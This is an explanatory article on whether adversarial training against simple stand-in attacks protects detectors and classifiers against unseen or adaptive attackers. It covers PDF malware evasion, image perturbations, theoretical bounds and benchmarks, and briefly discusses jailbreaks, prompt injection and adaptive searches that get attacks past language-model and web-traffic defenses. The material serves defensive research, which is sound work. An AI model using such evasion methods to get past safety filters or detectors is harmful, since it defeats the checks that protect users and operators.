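# Do defenses trained on simple stand-in attacks hold against real, unseen attackers?

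## What is a stand-in attack, and what counts as an unseen attacker?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately fool machine-learning models and how to stop them. An attacker may edit a malicious file until a scanner passes it, play synthetic speech to a telephone banking system, or reword a request until a chatbot gives an answer it should have refused. One common defense is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the attacked inputs. This training needs many attacks, but the ones defenders fear most are often slow to run, hard to build or not yet invented. Defenders therefore train on simpler stand-in attacks and hope the model will also resist the real ones.

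The first example is malicious PDF detection. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tried to make a detector called SL2013 resist EvadeML, an attack that Xu, Qi and Evans introduced in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016). SL2013 reduces each file to 6,087 yes-or-no entries, each recording whether the file contains a particular path through its tree of internal objects. EvadeML randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It then opens every variant in a sandbox, an isolated machine that shows whether the file still does its damage, and keeps the most promising variants to edit again. With 48 variants per generation and up to 20 generations, one malicious file can take about 960 sandbox runs. The defender has to repeat the attack after every round of training, because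 each round produces a different detector. To save time, Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on only 40 files per round.

A much quicker attack changes the row of zeros and ones that describes a malicious PDF, rather than the file itself. It picks an entry at random and flips it if the row then looks more harmless by enough to outweigh a small penalty for the change. It continues until no flip helps, then tries again from other starting points. It needs no sandbox because there is no file to open. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed shortcuts like this in three domains and found them between about 4 and 22,650 times faster per example than realistic attacks.

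### Editing numbers and editing things

In this example, flipping entries is the *stand-in attack*, a simplified, easy-to-run attack that the defender trains on in place of the one they fear. EvadeML is the *target attack*, which the defense must withstand in use or in the final test. The terms describe an attack's role, so EvadeML would be the stand-in if a defender trained on it while worrying about some other way of disguising a PDF.

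The two attacks also differ in what they edit. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the difference with a function φ that turns a real object *z*, such as a file, into a list of numbers *x* = φ(*z*). A *feature-space attack* edits *x* directly, while a *problem-space attack* changes *x* by editing *z* in a way that keeps the object working. For software, φ usually has no inverse, so an attacker who finds numbers that would fool the classifier may be unable to construct a file that produces them, and such a file may not exist. Tong and colleagues give the example of an attack that adds an object to a PDF while lowering the number that records the file's size.

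In Pierazzi and colleagues' scheme, a real edit must meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make it, the edited object must still work, the object must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the edit must survive routine cleaning such as the removal of dead code. Flipping bits in a row of numbers meets any of these conditions only by luck. Images are the easy case because nearly any small change to the pixels yields another image.

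An *attack primitive* is one simple operation, such as inserting an object or rewording a request, from which an attacker can build fuller attacks. Whoever draws up a list of primitives decides how finely to divide them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests language models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse), uses 67 primitives. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also catalogues jailbreak techniques. According to its project page, the list has about 397 primitives, condensed from 16,901 "skills" in 32 papers. So whether an attack counts as a new combination of known primitives depends on the list used.

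A *threat model* states what the attacker can change, what it knows and what resources it has. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks in much the same way. EvadeML's attacker wants a file that passes as harmless and still works. It can see the detector's score but not its internals, and it can insert, delete and swap objects. The bit-flipping attacker can set any entry to any value but is penalized for each flip. It can reach combinations of features that no PDF has, so it is not simply the weaker of the two. However, the penalty discourages large changes, which EvadeML can make without penalty as long as the file still runs.

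### The min-max formula

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked inputs, usually the worst ones that a search can find at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *y* is its correct label. δ is the change the attacker makes, so the model receives *x* + δ. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. The set *S* contains every change the attacker may make. For images, it often contains the changes that move no pixel by more than some small amount. "Max" means that the attacker picks the change in *S* that causes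 the highest loss. 𝔼 averages that loss over examples drawn from the data distribution *D*, and "min" means that the defender adjusts θ to make the average as small as possible.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually impossible for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulling it back inside *S* if it leaves. Nudging makes little sense for SL2013, a different kind of model with yes-or-no inputs, so Tong and colleagues use a rougher loop. They attack the detector, add the successful evasions to the training data, and retrain, until they find no new evasions or reach the round limit.

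If the loss is small for every δ in *S*, then no attack in *S* succeeds, but this guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside *S*. A stand-in attack is in effect a choice of *S* plus a method of searching it. The search may miss the worst change in *S*, which more computing can often fix. Or *S* may leave out what the real attacker does, and then a better search of the same set doesn't help.

### Four grades of "unseen"

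Papers on defenses often report success against "unseen" attacks. The word covers at least four situations, which differ a good deal in difficulty.

| Grade | What the defender has not seen | Example with malicious PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known attack | This particular attacked input | The same evasion program, run on a file outside the training set |
| New combination of known primitives | These operations used together | Deletion and insertion in one file, after training on each alone |
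| New attack family | This way of working | A payload planted in a harmless file, after training only on edits to malicious files |
| Adaptive attacker | Whatever the attacker devises after studying the defense | An attack built around a flaw in how the detector extracts its features |

A model that catches new instances of a known attack may have learned only the traces that one tool leaves. Combined attacks can also get past a detector that catches each one alone, because their effects can add up. Suppose a detector flags any file that scores above 0.5, and a malicious file scores 0.9. If two edits each lower the score by 0.3, the detector catches the file after either edit alone, at 0.6, but misses it after both, at 0.3.

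A new attack family may use parts of the input that the model did not learn to associate with attacks. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured this on web traffic, using detectors that either close a request as harmless or escalate it for review. One attack family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folder that a website serves. When the training data included path traversal, a detector built on the language model ModernBERT escalated nearly all of it. When they held that family out, the detector escalated between 50% and 81% of it across ten training runs. In both cases, the detector was allowed to escalate up to 5% of harmless requests. It also gave 37% to 60% of the held-out attacks less than a 5% chance of being attacks.

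How much the new family differs from the old ones also matters. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) describes a model trained against four families of prompt injection, which is text planted in material an AI system reads to redirect the system. The success rate of held-out families that used ordinary sentences fell from 33.4% to 3.4%, while the rate for those that used odd Unicode characters or flooded the input fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%, a difference that a single average over unseen attacks would have hidden.

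In practice, it is hard to tell a new combination from a new family. The final test in the speech-spoofing benchmark *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) contains 2 known and 11 unknown attacks, but the unknown ones may share techniques with the known. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) keeps the attacks in the training, development and evaluation sets separate, yet several evaluation attacks are development-set attacks with a new component added. Dabas and colleagues define "unseen" by date, with a cutoff of 15 August 2024, and hypothesize that later jailbreaks are largely recombinations of earlier skills. If they are right, many jailbreaks that appear to be new families are new combinations, which would help defenders.

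An adaptive attacker poses a different problem, because this attacker doesn't have to use anything new. A *static attack* is one that the attacker fixes before seeing the defense. *AI Security Leaderboard* counts even a conversation of several turns as static if the follow-up messages are fixed in advance. Tests with static attacks measure how often a defense works on average, but an adaptive attacker searches for the cases where it fails. If a filter stopped 98% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have about an 87% chance of getting through at least once, and someone who learns from each failure should do better than that.

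Kisielewicz and colleagues tested Clef, a commercial model, without training it on their attacks. Clef escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family, but a search guided by its own probabilities still got 26% of attacks past it within 150 queries. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since Clef's undisclosed training data may include these public attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of gap in defenses for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Carlini and colleagues had written in 2019 that defending against non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient."

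Some tests combine different grades of unseen attack. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) call an attack unforeseen if the defense's designer did not know of it and it leaves the true label unchanged. Their image attacks, which include artificial fog and snow, belong to new families, and a search tunes each one against the model being tested. This makes them harder to defend against than a fixed set of foggy pictures, but easier than an opponent who redesigns the attack around the defense.

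### Validation and generalizability

Tong and colleagues set out two tests for a stand-in. In *validation*, the defender hardens one detector with the stand-in and another with a single target attack, then runs the target attack afresh against both. If the first detector resists about as well as the second, the stand-in was a good proxy for that attack.

The result is hard to interpret without the second detector, though people are tempted to skip it because building it means running a resource-intensive attack many times. Suppose the detector trained on the stand-in stops 80% of attacks. If training on the real attack would have given 82%, the stand-in worked nearly as well as the real attack, but if it would have given 99%, the stand-in missed something important. The absolute numbers should be reported alongside the comparison, because two detectors that each stop only 10% of attacks also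 match.

*Generalizability* is whether a defense trained on one attack resists a collection of different target attacks. Even training on a real attack can fail to achieve this. A detector trained on EvadeML may learn to recognize little more than EvadeML's own patterns, as Tong and colleagues saw when they tested theirs against other attacks. Their criterion is that the defense should hold against all or most of the collection, so the result depends heavily on which attacks are chosen. If five attacks all work by inserting objects, testing against all five shows little more than testing against one.

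In Tong and colleagues' validation test, EvadeML searched against the hardened detector and adjusted to its scores, which is a harder test than replaying old files. Their generalizability test used a mix of attacks. Some respond to the detector's output, but one, Reverse Mimicry, is a fixed set of harmless PDFs with malicious code planted in them. Neither test by itself requires the attacker to redesign the attack after studying the defense.

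### Robust accuracy, attack success rate and equal error rate

*Robust accuracy* is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If an attacker alters 200 images and the model labels 150 of them correctly, robust accuracy is 75%.

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. If a tester tries 5 wordings of each of 10 forbidden requests and 10 of the 50 attempts work, the rate is 20%. But if those successes are spread over 6 of the requests, the tester succeeded on 60% of the requests, and some papers would report that figure instead, so it helps to check what a paper counts as an attempt. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones.

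*Equal error rate* applies to detectors that score each input and accept those above a threshold. It is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects the same share of genuine inputs as it accepts of fakes. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 genuine and 100 fake voice recordings. With a low threshold it rejects 2 genuine recordings and accepts 20 fakes, and with a high one it rejects 18 and accepts 4. At a threshold in between, it rejects 8 and accepts 8, so the equal error rate is 8%. Random guessing gives 50%. A low rate is good for whoever runs the system. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), the attacker runs the recognizer to identify disguised speakers, so a low rate means a strong attacker.

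The equal error rate can mislead for unseen attacks because its threshold is chosen after looking at the test results, including those for the new fakes. A bank has to set its threshold before the new fakes arrive, so a detector with a respectable equal error rate on a new kind of fake can still let most of them in at the threshold the bank actually uses. *ASVspoof 5* demoted the equal error rate in favor of a weighted error measure that counts accepting a fake as ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording. The main version of that measure also picks its threshold with hindsight, but a companion version fixes it in advance. Kisielewicz and colleagues set every threshold without the held-out family, which is closer to a defender's real situation.

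## When does theory say that protection against one attack carries over to another?

### Containment

Protection carries over most simply when the target attack uses only input changes from the set *S* that the defender trained against. For any model and data, if the model resists every change in *S* on a given input, it also resists any attacker limited to *S* on that input.

With images it is easy to work out which sets contain which. An L∞ attack of radius ε can change every pixel, each by at most ε. An L2 attack of radius ε can distribute its changes freely, provided that the square root of the sum of their squares is no more than ε. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each of *d* pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses a class by whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose the total for some image is on the correct side of zero by a margin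 *m*. The worst L∞ attack moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which cuts the margin by ε‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The worst L2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight and cuts the margin by ε‖*w*‖₂, where ‖*w*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The smallest radii that break the classifier are therefore

$$r_\infty=\frac{m}{\|w\|_1},\qquad r_2=\frac{m}{\|w\|_2}.$$

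For any vector *w* of *d* weights, ‖*w*‖₁ is at least ‖*w*‖₂ and at most √*d* times ‖*w*‖₂. So a classifier that withstands L∞ attacks at radius ε also withstands L2 attacks at radius ε. But a classifier that withstands L2 attacks at radius *r* is guaranteed to withstand L∞ attacks only up to radius *r*/√*d*. For a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, *d* is 10,000, so the guaranteed radius is 100 times smaller.

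How much protection is actually lost depends on the weights. If all 10,000 weights equal 1 and the margin is 100, an L2 attacker needs a radius of 1, while an L∞ attacker needs to move each pixel by only 0.01. If all the weight is on a single pixel, the two radii are equal.

The guarantees hold for neural networks too, because they come from the shapes of the two sets, but they are weak at the usual radii. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs with 3,072 numbers each, common radii are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. L∞ protection at 8/255 guarantees L2 protection only up to about 0.03, a sixteenth of the usual radius. L2 protection at 0.5 guarantees L∞ protection only up to about 0.009, less than a third of the usual radius. A model may do better, but containment is no reason to expect it.

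*S* has to be large enough to contain the real attack but small enough that its changes don't change the correct answer. The SL2013 detector receives every edited PDF as a row of zeros and ones, so training against every possible row would cover EvadeML and any other attack. But those rows include the ones that ordinary harmless files produce, so only a detector that flags every file could resist them all.

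Such a set is hard to specify for text attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on a language model's vulnerability, but only for attacks that stay within a fixed distance of the original input. The bound doesn't cover jailbreaks and prompt injections, which go beyond that distance.

### When the real attack is stronger than the stand-in

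Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, study a defender who trains against a source threat model *S* but faces an attacker with a target threat model *T* that includes all of *S* and more. *L*ₛ is the model's average loss when the attacker picks the worst change in *S*, and *L*ₜ is the same loss for *T*. *L*ₜ can't be smaller than *L*ₛ, and the problem is to limit how much larger it is.

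They split the model into a feature extractor *h*, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a final classifier that reads those numbers. The *variation* of *h* measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same input:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)}\ \text{distance}\big(h(u),\,h(v)\big)\Big]$$

*N*(*x*) is the set of versions of *x* that the attacker can produce under threat model *N*, *u* and *v* are any two of them, and the distance is the ordinary straight-line one. The bound is then

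$$L_T-L_S\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

σ is the most that the classifier's output can move per unit of movement in the features, and ρ is the most that the loss can move per unit of movement in the output. The proof starts from the worst version of an input in *T* and the worst version in *S*. Both belong to *T*, so the distance between their features is at most the maximum for *T*. Multiplying that maximum by σ and then by ρ gives an upper bound on the difference in loss.

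The defender can't measure *V*(*h*,*T*) because it depends on an attack the defender doesn't have. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an *expansion function* *s*, an increasing function with *s*(0) = 0 and *V*(*h*,*T*) ≤ *s*(*V*(*h*,*S*)) for every feature extractor *h* the defender might learn. If one exists, the defender can lower the bound by reducing variation under *S*, which the defender can measure.

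Sometimes no expansion function exists. If *S* contains only the unaltered input, variation under *S* is zero for every model, while variation under *T* can be anything. Dai and colleagues prove that a straight-line expansion function exists between the usual pixel distances for linear feature extractors that don't stretch some directions vastly more than others. Its slope again includes the factor √*d*. On synthetic data, the slope for expansion from L2 to L∞ rose from about 21 with 25 input dimensions to 39 with 100, close to the doubling that √*d* implies. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured 315 snapshots of networks during training and found that straight-line expansion functions with fairly small slopes held for all of them.

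The theory suggests training with a regularizer, a penalty that grows with the distance between the features of two attacked versions of the same image. Each training step searches for the two versions whose features are as far apart as possible. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that a standard network classified correctly. In the last column, for each image, the attacker could choose among the training attack, larger L∞ and L2 changes, slight warping and recoloring.

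| Training attack | Regularizer | No attack | Training attack | Training attack or warping | Any of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, radius 0.5 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2, radius 0.5 | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞, radius 8/255 | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞, radius 8/255 | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The improvement held up over three training runs. But an attacker with the full choice of attacks still succeeds on about 87% of images, and the L∞ model lost ten points of accuracy on unattacked images. That drop makes sense because the bound limits the gap between the two losses, not how high they are. For example, a model with constant features has no variation and therefore no gap, but it can only guess.

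The bound also predicts losses poorly. For the L∞ model without the regularizer, Dai and colleagues used the fitted slope to predict a loss of 12.85 when the attack radius doubled, but the measured loss was 2.44. Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of about 2.30, so the prediction was too high to rule out performance as bad as chance. With the regularizer, the prediction fell to 3.64, against a measured 1.76. In one L2 case, the measured loss was 1.51, higher than the predicted 1.16. A true upper bound can't be lower than the measured loss, so these predictions are better read as estimates.

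To quantify the protection, the defender needs to know how far *T* moves the features, or at least the slope that links *T* to *S*. Both require a description of *T* good enough to search it, and a defender who has that could often train on *T* directly. Without it, a defender who reduces variation under *S* is assuming, reasonably, that features that barely move under *S* will also barely move under *T*. The theory doesn't show that this holds when, for example, *S* flips bits and *T* edits PDFs.

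A second bound in the same paper is more useful for judging what makes a good stand-in. It replaces *V*(*h*,*T*) with a distance from *T* to *S*. Each version of an input that the target attacker can produce has some distance to the version in *S* with the most similar features, and the bound uses the largest of these distances. The bound is zero when *S* and *T* are the same. Dai and colleagues state it for a *T* that contains *S*, but the argument works without that condition. So a stand-in is good enough if every real attack has a close neighbor in *S*, measured by the model's own features, and the model handles that neighbor correctly with some margin. The stand-in doesn't have to contain the real attack or look like it.

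### The bound from domain adaptation

An older body of theory deals with shifts that no opponent chose, such as a spam filter trained on some users' email and then given to a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier *h* in a class *H*,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda .$$

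In this formula, *S* and *T* are the source and target domains, each with its own distribution of inputs, and the two ε terms are the classifier's error rates in them. λ is the lowest combined error that any classifier in *H* achieves across both domains, so it is large when no classifier in *H* suits both. The middle term, half the divergence, is the largest difference between the domains in how often two classifiers in *H* disagree. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs, this term is at least 0.39. Training on source data could have produced either classifier, because they give the same answer on nearly all source inputs, but the choice matters a lot in the target domain.

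Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence from unlabeled samples, essentially by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. For hypothesis classes of limited complexity, the estimate converges as the samples get larger.

A defender could treat inputs altered by the stand-in attack as the source and inputs altered by the real attack as the target. But estimating the divergence requires a sample from the target, which a defender doesn't have when the attack is unseen, and estimating λ also requires labels for that sample.

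The bound suits a static attack, such as a new speech synthesizer whose makers don't know about the detector, much better than it suits an adaptive attacker, who can choose the target distribution. Suppose a spam filter errs on 1% of source messages, and some other classifier in *H* makes no errors in either domain, so that λ is zero. The attacker finds one spam message that gets through and sends only copies of it, which raises the filter's target error to 100%. The bound still holds, but only because half the divergence has risen to at least 0.99, so any estimate of the divergence the defender made from last month's mail no longer applies.

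### When protections conflict

Training against one attack may do little to protect a model against another, and can even make it more vulnerable. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a classification task in which any model that resists one kind of change to its input is vulnerable to another.

In one version of their task, each input has one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is +1 or −1 and matches the correct class 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a noisy number that averages +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak clues gives the right class about 98% of the time. An L∞ attack of radius 0.04, which can change each clue by up to 0.04, can shift every weak clue to the other class's average but can't flip the strong one. An L1 attack, which limits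 the sum of the absolute changes, can flip the strong clue with a radius of 2. The same attack can change the sum of the weak clues by at most 2, which has little effect because that sum is typically around +200 or −200.

A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore survives the L∞ attack but fails against the L1 attack, and one that relies on the weak clues does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier, however it combines the clues, has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always naming the same class. They prove nearly the same result for L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts of the image. These results are consistent with the containment argument because neither attack set in the task contains the other.

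On real photographs the conflict is milder. A CIFAR-10 model trained on L∞ attacks of radius 4/255 classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1. Tramèr and Boneh trained another model on whichever of the two attacks worked better on each image, and it classified 61.1% correctly against the same choice of attacks. Judging from models trained on each attack separately, 66.2% would have been possible without any conflict. The first model therefore failed mostly because it had never trained on L1 attacks, and the conflict accounted for only about five points.

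Their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, went worse for a different reason. A model trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together seemed to resist all of them, but its accuracy was only about 50% against attacks that didn't use gradients, the slopes that tell an attacker which way to change each pixel. The model had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This stops small L∞ changes, but it also flattens the slopes that L1 and L2 attacks follow, so those attacks missed changes that would have fooled the model. The containment argument would have given a false guarantee here, because the model had never resisted the whole of *S*.

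According to Dai and colleagues, Croce and Hein proved in 2020 that certified protection against both L1 and L∞ attacks implies some protection against attacks under every Lp distance in between, including L2.

### Guarantees for unknown attacks

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study what a defender can guarantee with access to the attack itself but no description of the perturbations the attacker can use.

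The strongest kind of access is a perfect attack oracle, which takes any model and labeled input and either returns a change that fools the model or certifies that none exists. One of their algorithms queries the oracle on each training example, updates the model on any successful attacks, and repeats until a full pass finds none. This is close to the retraining loop that Tong and colleagues used on PDFs. The algorithm provably produces a model that resists attacks on new inputs if some classifier in the model class resists all the attacks and the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by presenting examples one at a time.

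Suppose a detector flags files whose score exceeds a cutoff, and there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. A good learner can rule out at least half the remaining cutoffs after each mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. If the cutoff can take any value in a continuous range, the number of mistakes has no limit. Montasser and colleagues show that the guarantee is impossible for any class of classifiers without such a limit. Even linear classifiers with continuous inputs therefore can't have the guarantee unless the defender knows more about the attack.

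Real attack programs aren't perfect oracles. For an imperfect program, Montasser and colleagues guarantee a low error rate only against that same program, and only if it doesn't change. They warn that a different or adapted attacker could do much better. They also consider a defender who watches a live attacker, learns the true label after every successful attack, and updates the model. However the attacker adapts, its total number of successes is then at most the Littlestone dimension, which is 10 in the cutoff example. This bound still assumes that some classifier in the class resists every attack. Both results require access to the real attack, or a search over it, so they don't justify training on a substitute.

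In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker submit any inputs, whether or not they are related to honest ones. But the classifier may abstain, and it sees the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which to answer. It needs the option to abstain because it would otherwise have to guess about inputs unlike anything in training. It also needs the whole batch, because an attacker could otherwise find one error and repeat it, and each copy would look normal by itself.

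Rejectron first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches the same class of models for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training data but disagrees on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a small share of the remaining inputs. The true labeling rule is one of the candidates in this search, so when the search stops, the first classifier can be wrong on only that small share. Rejectron still answers most non-adversarial inputs, because every second classifier it found agreed with the first on the training data.

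The guarantee assumes that the labeling rule stays the same between training and use, and that it belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures a class's complexity as the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 examples each for training and testing, the formula limits both errors on the test batch and abstentions on honest inputs to about 6%, with 99% confidence. These limits shrink with the square root of the number of examples, more slowly than in ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better.

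They tested a simplified version of the algorithm on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, an attacker took one image that the classifier got wrong and submitted 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without looking at the test batch, had an error rate of about 77% on the test set containing these copies. The simplified algorithm kept errors low while rejecting few normal letters. It had learned to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, which is easy when the test set contains thousands of near-identical images.

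Rejectron also assumes that the defender can always find the best-fitting classifier in the class, but finding it is often too slow. Two later papers give faster methods. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) restricts the distribution of the training data, and *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) lets the learner ask for the labels of points it chooses. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that any guarantee against arbitrary shifts must either assume some structure or let the system decline to act.

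Abstention has a drawback, because the guarantee doesn't limit how many of the attacker's inputs the classifier rejects, or how many honest inputs of a new kind. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 and then given scans of the first COVID patients. It could meet the guarantee by abstaining on all the new scans, which helps if a radiologist is available to look at them.

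## Do image classifiers trained on small pixel changes resist other distortions?

Most research on adversarial training for images uses L∞ and L2 changes to pixels as stand-ins for real attacks. These are quick to run because a neural network can compute the gradient, and clipping or scaling down the changes keeps the image in the allowed set. A single number, the radius, limits how much the attacker may change, so laboratories can compare results.

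Real attackers have no reason to stay within that radius. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. Their 2019 study introduced the term "unforeseen attack," according to Dai and colleagues. The study remains the basic test of whether training on pixel changes helps against other distortions. Such training does help, but a model trained on the actual distortion does far better.

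### Fog, snow and warping

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models against eight attacks at various strengths. They used ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Two of the attacks, L∞ and L2, are the ones a defender would normally train on. The other six make up a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, and defenders are supposed to keep them out of training:

- L1 changes a limited total amount across all pixels.
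- Elastic warps the image.
- JPEG alters the frequency values that JPEG compression stores.
- Fog, snow and Gabor cover parts of the image with simulated weather or striped noise.

Random fog or snow has little effect on a classifier, but these attacks search for patterns that make it misclassify images with high confidence. The resulting snowflakes are fainter than the random ones.

Results depend heavily on the size of the distortion. One L2-trained model seemed to resist small warps but failed on large ones. Kang and colleagues therefore test each attack at six sizes. At the smallest, a model trained on the attack loses almost no accuracy, and at the largest, that model's accuracy falls below 25% or people can no longer tell what the picture shows.

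They then compare the model with one that had the advantage of training on the attack. Their score, *UAR* (Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness), is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc(*A*, ε) is the model's accuracy under attack *A* at size ε. ATA(*A*, ε) is the best accuracy that adversarial training on *A* achieves at that size. For the L∞ attack, the ATA values average about 60%, so a model that averages 30% accuracy over the six sizes scores about 50. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as if its designer had known the attack. The benchmark's overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six unforeseen attacks.

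| Training attack and size | Accuracy with no attack (%) | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞, 16 and L2, 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

(The sizes use pixel values from 0 to 255.)

Training on small L∞ changes tripled the model's score on unseen attacks. But increasing the size of those changes from 4 to 32 raised the score on L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 and lowered the score on unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. A team that tested only with L∞ attacks would have chosen the model that did worse on unseen attacks.

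The best L2-trained model reached 50.7. It scored well against L∞ attacks partly because L2 changes of size 2,400 on these images include every L∞ change up to about 6. L2 training also helped considerably against warping, snow and Gabor noise, though not against fog. The overlap with L∞ doesn't obviously explain this, since these distortions look nothing like small pixel changes. For each of these attacks, models trained on that same attack scored above 80, and often above 90.

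Adding a second attack to training helped little. One approach trained on either the L∞ or the L2 attack for each image, whichever worked better, as Tramèr and Boneh did with L∞ and L1. This doubled the computation and raised the unforeseen score by 0.2. Other combinations made models less robust. A model trained on large elastic warps scored 91 against warping, but one trained on both those warps and L∞ changes scored 43.

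Some methods that use no attacks also helped a little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a standard network's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its ordinary accuracy. Training another network on about a billion extra images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

The absolute accuracies behind these scores somewhat overstate robustness, because each attack had to push the image toward one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any misclassification.

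### Replacing pixel distance with perceptual distance

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixel values by a lot, yet the picture looks the same. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) therefore keeps the min-max formula but allows the attacker any change within a certain *perceptual distance* of the original image.

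Their distance measure, LPIPS, is computed with an image-recognition network. The defender feeds both images through the network, records the activations at each layer, puts them on a common scale and measures the straight-line distance between the two sets. Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgment by showing people pairs of images for one second each and asking whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

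*Perceptual adversarial training* searches for the image within this distance of the original that causes the highest loss, then trains the classifier on it. The search is harder than with pixel distances because a neural network computes the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective when the image exceeds the distance limit.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, the small color photographs from the previous section. Dai and colleagues trained the models in the fourth and sixth rows, using their penalty on how far an attack can move the model's features for the sixth.

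| Training attack | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | Warping | Worst of four attacks | Perceptual attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
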